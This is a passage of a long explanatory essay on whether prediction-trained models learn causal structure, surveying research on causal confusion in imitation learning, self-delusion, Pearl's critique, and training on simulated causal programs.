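The post is about passive training, which rewards any correlation that lowers the loss. Suppose someone tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days, and the records list clothes and purchases but not the weather. A model trained on these records will use shorts to predict ice cream purchases, because the two are correlated.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. In the post's example, a person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't, so how well shorts predict ice cream depends on the climate. People in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time in a town where four in five shorts-wearing days are sunny, but only 38% of the time in a town where one in five are. A model trained on equal numbers of these days from both towns, with nothing to show which town each record came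 from, will predict 57.5%, which is wrong in both towns even with unlimited records.

A model that relies on a correlation makes poor forecasts when that correlation breaks. It can also lead to poor decisions when someone uses it to choose actions. For example, shorts and ice cream both sell well in hot weather, so a model might recommend handing out free shorts to sell more ice cream. A deployed model's actions also change its surroundings, which creates situations where the old correlations no longer hold.

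The post treats two problems as one. Adding the towns' names to the records would correct the forecasts, but a model with perfect forecasts for each town could still be wrong about how free shorts would affect ice cream sales, because it has learned only how often people who chose to wear shorts buy ice cream. Text usually contains many clues about where and when someone wrote it, so forecasting errors of this kind may shrink as models get better at using context. The mistake about free shorts can remain until the data include people who wore shorts for some other reason.

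A comment on the post, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data), objects that deep networks are not limited to the variables recorded in their data. A network could infer a hidden common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, much as Gregor Mendel inferred units of inheritance that nobody had observed. The reply to this comment was that a model can propose hidden causes but can never know which are right without labels or interventions, and that Mendel needed interventions too. Mendel did choose which pea plants to cross, but "never" is too strong, because observation can settle some causal questions under suitable assumptions.

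The post does not predict that scaling will fail. It says causal confusion is more likely to keep models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent, and that flawed models might still be powerful and widely used.

### Copying the brake light

The mechanism goes back to research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by predicting what an expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the light predicts braking very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the network does not brake and the light stays off. A second network,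 which cannot see the dashboard, has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by showing the imitator the expert's previous action. In Pong, they printed a symbol for that action in a corner of the screen. The imitator that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the one that didn't, but it scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them.

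They also cite a driving experiment that other researchers ran in the game GTA V. Its two networks had the same design, but only one saw the car's recent path:

| Network | Prediction error on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Did not see it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the distances support the same conclusion. This is a difficulty for the scaling hypothesis because scaling laws describe prediction error, and the worse driver had the lower prediction error.

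De Haan and colleagues used interventions to remedy the problem. They trained one network that could choose actions using any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets and kept the one that earned the most reward. For a simulated hopping robot, this took tens of trial runs, compared with about 1,500 for a rival method that also trained in the simulator.

Not everyone accepts the causal diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions a rival account, in which the imitator's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the demonstrations. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

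### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The driving network's input at least included the pedestrian, but imitation is harder when the records omit something the expert knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, so half of them read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

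A sequence model that learns these records perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2 and, once a box is opened, predicts a prize with certainty. This prediction is correct when the expert chooses the box. When the model plays by itself, it picks a box at random, adds that choice to the sequence it is continuing, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model uses its own random choice as evidence about where the prize is.

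The correction is to treat the choice as an intervention. As in the hospital example, do(box 1) deletes the arrow from the hidden fact to the action, so the prize is still equally likely to be in either box:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues take a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A careless expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose that an imitator starts with a probability of 20% for each arm being the best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It should multiply the starting probability by the chance of losing. If it also counts its own pull as evidence, it multiplies by the chance that the expert would have made that pull:

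| How the pull is treated | Weight for arm 3 | Weight for each other arm | Probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.03 / 0.09 = 33% |
| As do(arm 3) | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.65 = 8% |

The loss raised the probability from 20% to 33%, when it should have lowered it to 8%. After five losing pulls of arm 3 in a row, the probability would be 89% instead of 0.1%. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds for each rule. With the uncorrected rule, two runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. With the corrected rule, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm.

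According to Ortega and colleagues, neither a larger model nor more recordings will remove the bias, because even a data set with every possible sequence of moves would reflect knowledge that the expert had and the model lacks. Training can teach the model the corrected rule if an expert who knows the hidden fact watches it play and says what the right move was at each step. The bias is negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

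In text, the hidden facts are whatever writers knew but did not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so after writing this guess, the model gives Maxwell a higher probability in everything it writes next.

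*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake light and self-delusion as one problem, with a hidden confounder in both, but they would need different fixes. Covering the dashboard helps the driver because the reason for braking is visible in the image. Filtering the box records wouldn't help, because nothing in them shows where the next prize is.

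### Whether larger models and broader data help

The post's authors list four questions on which their argument turns:

- Do the training data contain misleading correlations?
- Will large models pick them up?
- Will deployed models change their surroundings too fast for further training to keep up?
- Can fine-tuning correct what the model learned from prediction?

They expected the first three answers to largely support their view, and thought the question about fine-tuning was the most important and the most uncertain. One commenter pointed to research in which a network had learned reliable features but wasn't using them, and retraining only its last layer was enough to make it use them.

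The main objection is that the causally correct model should also be the best predictor. One commenter argued that a true causal structure compresses the data better than a spurious correlation because it accounts for more facts at once, so models should discard spurious correlations as they grow. This is plausible in the brake light example, but it fails in the boxes example, where the deluded model already predicts its data as well as possible. Another commenter noted that people also learn most of their science from books. A model that has read enough about causation, and about models like itself, might foresee its own mistakes. The authors found it plausible that models would say the right things, but were more sceptical that they would reason that way internally.

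Recent experiments give the optimists some support. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate people playing video games, using more than 8,300 hours of human play. Causal reasoning improved with model size and training data, and the best model played at a level competitive with people. These games resemble the brake-light case because much of what a player reacts to is on the screen.

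Results are worse when training data grow without the right kind of variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in robot control to training sets assembled from smaller collections, each with little variety and very different from the others. Suppose one laboratory films only drawer-opening, from the left, and another films only cup-lifting, from the right. A robot trained on both collections can identify the task from the camera angle and ignore its instructions. Adding a third collection of the same sort leaves this shortcut in place, but filming both tasks from both sides removes it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that some general-purpose robot models tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

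Hidden causes also remain a problem. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a hidden variable confounded the demonstrations, and its distribution changed after training. Every ordinary imitator fell to nearly 0% success. Versions that adjusted for the confounding kept much more of their performance, but one also fell to 0% in mazes with a simulated humanoid.

For language models, the effect of size is mixed. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) gave 21 models pairs of true statements and asked whether one explained the other. Larger models recognised more of the real explanations, but they also accepted more pairs in which one statement did not explain the other. Part of this second increase is an artefact, since the smallest models said "no" to almost everything. A balanced score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, generally rose with size but levelled off between 0.50 and 0.58.

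### Training on the results of actions

The post considers several remedies. Collecting data that match every future use is impractical, especially for tasks nobody has done before. Methods that search for relationships that hold across environments need data labeled by environment. Continual training in deployment would be slow, and an action could cause a disaster before the model learned from it. The remaining options are fine-tuning on human feedback, which might require too much feedback, and a more speculative approach of prompting the model to state the causal knowledge it has read and then training it on those statements.

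In *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, the researcher Leon Lang accepts much of this diagnosis and suggests that developers have been scaling the wrong thing. Predicting a static record teaches a model P(X | Y), but acting well requires P(X | do(A)), where A is the model's own action. Lang expects further progress from models that learn through continuing interaction with users and the world, which would give them the right kind of data. One reply was that reinforcement learning needs far more data than text prediction, because text condenses centuries of human abstraction into few words.

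The causal part of Lang's argument is sound. A model's sampled action depends only on its input and on random numbers. Developers can record that input, so no unrecorded fact can influence both the action and its result. Among cases with the same input, the actions are therefore as good as randomised.

This does not hold when reinforcement learning uses recordings of someone else's actions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied Atari games in which the learner could not see parts of the screen that had guided the recorded player, such as the radar in a helicopter game. A method designed to account for the hidden information clearly outperformed the standard methods.

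Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were the same in every game, and the other five varied at random. A small model trained on the games of experts who knew the whole code learned to predict success even when it was guessing the last five switches. Fine-tuning it on its own games, with the failures marked, cut a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice can't reveal the five positions that will vary in the next game. A model trained on random play alone succeeded 0.05% of the time, so nearly all of the first model's skill came from the expert games.

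Douglas and colleagues also found that a model can correct mistaken forecasts of its own later choices by acting and retraining on the results. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and everything else loses. Among random players, 1/4 start with a heart and win, and 1/8 win with three diamonds. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond. Each time the model retrains on its own wins, its odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and on towards 1. They prove that such retraining converges on an optimal strategy in any finite game of this type, provided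 the model initially gives every move some chance.

### Language models and their own mistakes

Something like self-delusion also appears in language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. They then altered the models' earlier answers so that a controlled share were wrong. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Someone who has made many errors will probably make more, so a good predictor of text should produce more errors when the preceding text contains many.

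Larger models coped better with long error-free records of their earlier answers, but size did not reduce their sensitivity to errors, even above 200 billion parameters. By contrast, Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering maintained their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed these models towards success at the task instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have ignored their earlier answers, as their written reasoning suggested. Deleting the earlier answers also helped the ordinary models, which favours this second explanation.

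Reasoning models do worse when the faulty work concerns the problem they are solving. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that models shown failed attempts at a problem tended to repeat similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the attempts incorrect. Frontier models lost less accuracy than small ones, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, got steadily worse as it revised its own work. Following a draft can be reasonable because drafts are often right, but that does not justify copying one labelled incorrect.

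Initial confidence only partly protects a model. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. The two accuracies were almost unrelated for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.13) and moderately related for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52). Reinforcement learning and better models therefore seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

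### Which causes a model's actions reach

Acting shows a model only the effects of what it changes. Coding comes closest to a controlled experiment, because an agent can alter one line, rerun the tests and compare the results, then restore the old version and try another change on the same inputs. If the program is deterministic, this even answers counterfactual questions. A browsing agent learns what a click or a search does to a page, but ordering a supplement online doesn't show whether the supplement works. In a chat, the action is a reply, and the result is the user's next message or a grader's score.

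A model that has interventional data may still use them poorly. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained small language models to infer causal direction in artificial worlds. With mixed types of evidence, a 25-million-parameter model got the direction backwards in 19 of 50 worlds, and a 930-million-parameter model did so in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave a valid answer. A matching large model that did not receive the mixture got the direction backwards in only 3 of 50 worlds, but found the right direction in just 14. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. *CausaLab* (2026) found that an agent can also succeed at a task before its interventions have established which causal model is right.

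In medicine, training usually doesn't test a model's answers on patients. Suppose a model answers thousands of questions about treatments and a grader compares the answers with published guidelines. The intervention is do(answer) and the outcome is the score. If a guideline is based on raw totals like those in the hospital example, the model will get full marks for advising against a drug that helps, and more training of this kind would make it give that advice more consistently.

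Models are even less able to experiment with economic and social policy. No training environment lets a model raise interest rates in one country and leave them alone in an identical one, or send half of a generation to different schools. A simulator lets the model act, but the effects follow from its designers' assumptions. Economists can rarely run such experiments either, so they rely on accidents of history that resemble experiments and on arguments about what else might explain the results. A language model can read about both, but its training on these questions is still passive, however much reinforcement learning it has had on others.

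## The case that prediction at scale produces causal models

Researchers who expect scale to produce causal models accept the theorems that support Pearl, but reply that passive data such as text need not be observational. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks. She later reasons that eating a cake will help her either way, because she can reach the key if she grows and creep under the door if she shrinks. A reader changes nothing in Alice's world, but learns what followed from one action and how Alice reasoned about another.

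When text reports interventions, a model can answer questions about their effects through ordinary prediction. Suppose a model reads case notes from a hospital where doctors chose who got a drug, and 58% of those patients recovered. It also reads reports of a trial where a coin flip decided, and 70% of the patients who got the drug recovered. The forecast of recovery with the lowest average loss is then 58% after "the doctor prescribed the drug" and 70% after "the coin came up heads, so the patient got the drug". The second forecast is the probability of recovery given do(drug).

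A model could do this by memorising two percentages. Optimists make the stronger claim that text contains far too many such reports to memorise individually, so the most efficient way to predict them is to learn the causes behind them and calculate the results. Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, reject Pearl's original critique without accepting this claim. They argue that Pearl overlooked causal reasoning based on knowledge instead of data, and that GPT-4 refuted the critique. But they also think that language models only recognise patterns in causal language, with no insight into mechanisms. They leave open the possibility that causal inference is itself a very abstract form of pattern recognition.

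### Counterfactual questions about unfamiliar systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested the stronger claim with an artificial language that describes small causal systems. Each system has four variables, and each variable follows an equation of this form:

Vj = wjj + Σi<j wij × Vi + Uj

Uj is a random term that follows a bell curve centred on zero. There are ten weights w, four of them constants and one for each of the six possible arrows. Each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, which allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different systems.

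The language has two types of sentence. A data sentence gives a system's code (four arbitrary letters), up to two interventions, and the variables' values in one noisy sample. An inference sentence gives a system's code, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable. For example, if V2 = 1 − V1 + U2, and V1 was 0.5 and V2 was 0.8, then U2 must have been 0.3, so V2 would have been −0.7 if V1 had been set to 2. This is the three-step calculation from the example of Joe's homework.

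Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token of these sentences. For 1,000 of the systems, it saw only data sentences. They then asked it counterfactual questions:

| Systems | Network's average error in the mean | Error from always giving the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both types of sentence in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
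| Data sentences only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

The network did equally well on systems for which its training data contained no counterfactual answers, so memorization cannot explain the result. It must have inferred each system's weights from the data sentences and applied a method of calculation learned from other systems.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained simple linear decoders to read each weight from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. At the best layer for each weight, the decoders were right between 50% and 100% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Since the network's answers were almost perfect, the lower figures suggest that it stores some weights in a form that a linear decoder cannot fully read.

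A decoder can also pick up information that a network holds but does not use. To check for this, Butkus and Kriegeskorte altered the activations in the middle of a calculation until the decoder read the weight of the arrow from V1 to V2 as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to the correct ones for a system with the new weight.

This refutes the claim that training by prediction can never produce a causal model, but the conditions were favourable. Every system was linear, the variables always came in the same causal order, and there were no hidden common causes, so observation alone would be enough to determine each system's weights. The network was also trained on about 174 million worked counterfactual answers, whereas ordinary text rarely gives exact ones. In the published abstract, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge.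 In a thread about the paper, Butkus (2025) says it is an open question whether the findings extend to real language models.

Other researchers argue that predictors can also learn causal structure from records that contain no interventions. A good next-token predictor has to learn which events are independent of each other, and under the usual assumptions those independencies reveal part of the causal graph. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) develops this idea for GPT-style networks. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, use trained predictors to find causes in single streams of events, such as a vehicle's diagnostic log. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that the causal graphs recovered from such a model become more accurate with more data and more varied data. These methods could not distinguish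 the copying lamp from the hidden coin, but they suggest that scale helps when the records contain enough information to identify the cause.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Records of experiments can also teach a model how to experiment. Earlier researchers had trained agents to do this by reinforcement learning. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first to show that imitation is enough, if the agent can intervene after training.

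They start with an argument about what is possible in principle. Suppose an expert always begins by setting each variable in turn and watching what changes, then uses the results to pursue a goal. An imitator can copy this opening routine in a system it has never seen, because the routine is the same every time. It then has the information it needs to work out the causal structure, so it could in principle choose as well as the expert.

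In the main experiment, each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert experimented for five steps, then tried to maximize one named variable. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the tests, the strongest influence on E came from D or ran through D. The imitator discovered this influence from its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value or following correlations.

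Lampinen and colleagues then used ten variables and told the agent which five mattered in each episode. The agent learned to test only those five, once each, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

They also found that explanations can separate causes that the records alone do not. Suppose the correct object in every recorded episode is both the only red one and the only striped one. The choices do not show whether colour or pattern matters, but the remark "correct, because it is the only red one" does. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

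The imitators had to intervene during the tests because watching was not enough. How well the strategies carried over also depended on the variety of graphs in training. The expert in these records started each episode without knowing the graph, so the imitator could see everything the expert's choices were based on. In Ortega and colleagues' two-box game, the expert already knew where the prize was, and imitation led to self-delusion. Published experiments are closer to Lampinen's records when researchers report all their reasons, and closer to the two-box game when they leave out something they relied on.

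### Good predictions without the mechanism

Prediction does not always produce a model that works on new problems. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) fine-tuned language models on written observations from an invented world. Its variables were true or false, and the researchers knew every causal rule. The models learned individual rules, and coped with changed frequencies if training had included some examples of the change. They struggled to combine rules into new causal chains, handle new arrangements of variables, and transfer what they had learned to related tasks.

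The first failure matters most here because chaining known rules requires no new data. The study concludes that current models learn local causal facts without forming an accurate model of the whole. This seems to contradict Butkus and Kriegeskorte, but their network was trained on tens of thousands of systems, with worked answers for nearly all of them. Fine-tuning on one invented world is less likely to teach a model a general method. The study is therefore better evidence of what models learn from fine-tuning than of what they can work out when given the rules.

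In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, using 20 billion tokens that recorded the positions of planets over time. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers looked for a mechanism behind these predictions. They wanted to know whether the transformer was more like Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits by fitting ellipses to them, or Isaac Newton, whose law of gravitation also explains the ellipses and applies to other problems.

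They gave the network a little data on a new task and tested how it filled in the rest. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, forces should have been easy for it to learn, because they follow from masses and positions. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

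Vafa and colleagues found much the same failure when they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The network's failure therefore doesn't seem to be due only to the fact that a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, which makes the mass hard to infer from the records.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always choose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move only requires knowing which moves are legal, so a network can treat boards that allow the same moves alike. Other researchers had read the board from an Othello network's activations, and when they edited this representation, the network's moves changed to match the edited board. A network can therefore use a representation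 of the board for the task it was trained on without relying on it for new tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbital failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors.

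The result then depended on how many past positions the network was given. With 100, a linear decoder could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's laws because they give the planet's location and velocity, so Liu and colleagues supplied some of the physics themselves by choosing that number. They also did not repeat the test on new tasks, so a readable force does not show that the network could have applied Newton's law elsewhere.

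Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that lower loss leads to deeper understanding. The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions than the one that computed forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. More data improved the network's map of the bins, but the gains slowed sharply when there were 7,000 bins, and widening the network hardly helped.

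The records contained enough information to find the law, since Newton found it from similar ones, but they included no planets that had been disturbed. If a rocket pushed a planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer predict its path, while the force law would still give the next position from the new velocity. Training on many such pushes would reward a network for learning the force law, though neither study tried it. Text describes many disturbances, so it may encourage causal models more than orbits do.

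### What a robust agent must know

The experiments show that prediction can produce a causal model but doesn't always. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts instead with an agent that copes well with change and examines what it must know.

They measure performance by regret, which is the average payoff of the best possible policy minus the average payoff of the agent's own. If 70% of patients would recover under the best policy and 65% under the agent's, the agent's regret is 0.05. The agent has to keep its regret low after a wide range of changes to its environment, without further training. It is told what the changes are, so it does not have to detect them.

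The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any of the others. Examples include fixing a variable at a value, raising it by a set amount, or swapping "on" and "off". The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there from the first day, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

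They prove that, in almost every environment, anyone who knows an optimal agent's choices under all these changes can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities. The graph includes every variable that affects the agent's payoff, even those the agent cannot see. The theorem applies when the agent's decision does not affect those variables and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The exceptional environments form a set of measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

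### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether lamp Y is on, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. An outsider wants to find θ, the probability that Y is on after someone switches lamp X on by hand. Neither the agent nor the outsider can see the lamps.

The outsider tells the agent that someone will switch X on with probability q and otherwise switch Y off. If θ is the probability that Y is on when X is switched on, Y will be on with probability q × θ, so the agent should bet on "on" only if q × θ is more than 1/2. The outsider raises q from zero and notes when the bet changes. If this happens at q = 0.625, then 0.625 × θ = 1/2, so θ = 0.8. (If θ is below 1/2, the bet never changes, and the outsider can use a mixture that sometimes switches Y on instead.) Doing the same with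 X switched off gives a second probability, and if the two differ, X affects Y.

An imperfect agent may change its bet too early or too late. The average loss from a wrong bet is |2 × q × θ − 1|, so an agent whose regret never exceeds 0.02 can be wrong only when q × θ is between 0.49 and 0.51. The outsider's estimate of θ will then be between 0.784 and 0.816. With a regret of at most 0.01, it will be between 0.792 and 0.808, so halving the regret halves the error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to regret when the regret is small. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links. With a regret of up to 0.25, the outsider in this example would know only that θ is at least 0.6.

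They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low under such changes. An agent with such a model can pursue other goals in the same environment without new data. They suggest this might explain how narrow training can produce broad competence.

The theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model. It does not require the agent to contain or consult anything like a causal graph. An agent that used a vast table listing the right choice for every possible change would also meet the theorem's conditions, though no real system could store such a table. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how a system reasons, but it does rule out an agent handling every such change using correlations alone.

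### Long-term goals and memory

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, assumes a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. It applies to an agent that can see the full state of its environment and pursue goals with many steps. If the agent's regret is low across enough goals, one can recover a predictive model of the environment from its choices. "World model" has no settled meaning, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), but here it means the probability of each next state after each action.

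To see why long goals help, suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, using the same push each time. Before it starts, it chooses one of two goals: "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times". If its choice changes when k reaches about 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes. Longer goals give a more precise estimate. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error in the original theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length, or depth, of the goals, so making goals four times as long halves the error. The paper also extends the result to agents that cannot see everything and to less general agents.

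This model describes the effects of the agent's own actions. It doesn't have to show how the parts of the environment affect each other, or what would happen if something other than the agent changed them, so it is weaker than the causal model in the 2024 theorem.

Both theorems assume that someone tells the agent its goal or which change has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out for themselves how their environment behaves. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memory contents in each environment.

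They illustrate this with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is up or down, but in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. It can only find out by trying one. Agents without memory reached the right end in 19% of episodes, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because they often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When they first arrived at the fork, a decoder could not tell from their internal state whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried one arm and come back, it could tell with 97% to 100% accuracy.

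Yamin and colleagues also prove that an agent's memory can contain a model of what its actions do, but the proof needs a much stronger assumption. The memory must contain enough information to predict how well each action would serve a set of special one-step goals, and predicting this amounts to predicting the next state. The second theorem's assumption is therefore close to its conclusion. In the experiment, a decoder using one agent's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome.

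### From robust agents to larger models

The 2024 theorem supports the case for scaling only if larger models become robust to more and more changes, which the theorem doesn't establish. It also requires an agent to cope with local interventions on every relevant variable and all mixtures of those interventions, which is far beyond any current system and beyond people too. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but less.

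They argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't generalise without one. But they say that this incentive does not guarantee success, and that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. They consider it an open question whether current methods are enough.

The theorem also supports part of Pearl's case. If robustness requires a causal model, a system that lacks one will fail after some changes, however well it predicts familiar data. Pearl and the optimists can agree that general ability requires causal models and still disagree about whether training on text produces them.

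That depends partly on whether lower loss on text leads to lower regret after unfamiliar changes. More compute could reduce both if the text describes many interventions in many settings, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's work suggests. But average loss can also improve through shortcuts that work only in familiar conditions. A medical model might get better at predicting notes from ordinary wards by learning each hospital's prescribing habits. This would appear as progress in a scaling law fitted to those notes, but it would not prepare the model for the doctor's new ward.

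## The case that the gap lies in training data and tools

Training a model to answer causal questions requires correct answers, which are scarce. Experiments are expensive, and none can show how a patient would have fared without a treatment she received. Some researchers therefore think that language models reason poorly about causes mainly because they have practiced on so few questions with verified answers, and that the learning method does not prevent them from reasoning well. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had about 174 million worked counterfactual answers to learn from, and its own answers were almost perfect. On this view, compute helps when developers use it for simulators that generate such answers, for training on those answers, or for tools that do the inference for the model.

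### Writing causal models as programs

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, have language models write structural causal models as Python programs. Each variable gets a function that computes it from its causes and a chance term. Running the program yields the correct answers, so nobody has to know them in advance. The language model builds each program one variable at a time:

1. It writes a program with a single variable.
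2. It reads a summary of the program so far and proposes one new variable, naming its causes and effects.
3. It writes the code for the new variable and updates any variables that the new one affects.
4. An ordinary program checks that the graph has no loops, that it has the requested shape and that the code runs. If a check fails, the language model tries again.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system is large enough. When GPT-5 wrote a 20-variable system in one go, only 50 of 100 attempts were correct, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 5 right. Building one variable at a time was more reliable as systems grew.

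For an intervention question, the checker fixes the variable's value and reruns the program. A counterfactual question takes the same three steps as Joe's homework, except that several values of the chance terms may fit what happened. Suppose a variable is "on" when its chance term is 1 or 2 and "off" when it is 3. If the variable was on, its chance term could have been 1 or 2. The checker keeps every combination of chance terms that reproduces the observation, makes the change, and reruns the program with each. Any answer that matches one of the results counts as correct, although the main experiments focus on questions with only one possible result.

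The training systems use meaningless four-letter variable names, so a model can't answer by recalling facts about the world.

### Training from small systems to large ones

Astorga and colleagues used these programs to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The model first attempted questions about two-variable systems, and they fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the correct answer. The fine-tuned model then moved on to systems with four variables, then six, then eight. For the same number of questions, this order worked better than practising on only the smallest or only the largest systems. It also worked better than training on the original model's solutions to systems of all sizes, probably because that model could solve few of the large ones.

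The tests used new systems with one to ten variables, and an answer had to give the value of every variable:

| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.73% | 18.26% |
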